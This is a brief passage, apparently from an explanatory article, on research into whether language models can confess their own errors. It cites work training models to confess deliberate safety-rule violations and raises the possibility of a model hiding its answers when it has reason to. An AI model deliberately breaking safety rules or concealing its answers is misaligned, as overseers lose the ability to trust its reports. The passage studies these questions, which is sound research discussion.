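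A model can also be willing to admit its errors but unaware of them. Yona and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules. The training succeeded for those violations but did not carry over to factual errors. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't report errors they don't represent internally. Trivia and exam questions give a model no reason to hide its answers, so good calibration on them is weak evidence about what it would do if it had a reason to hide them.
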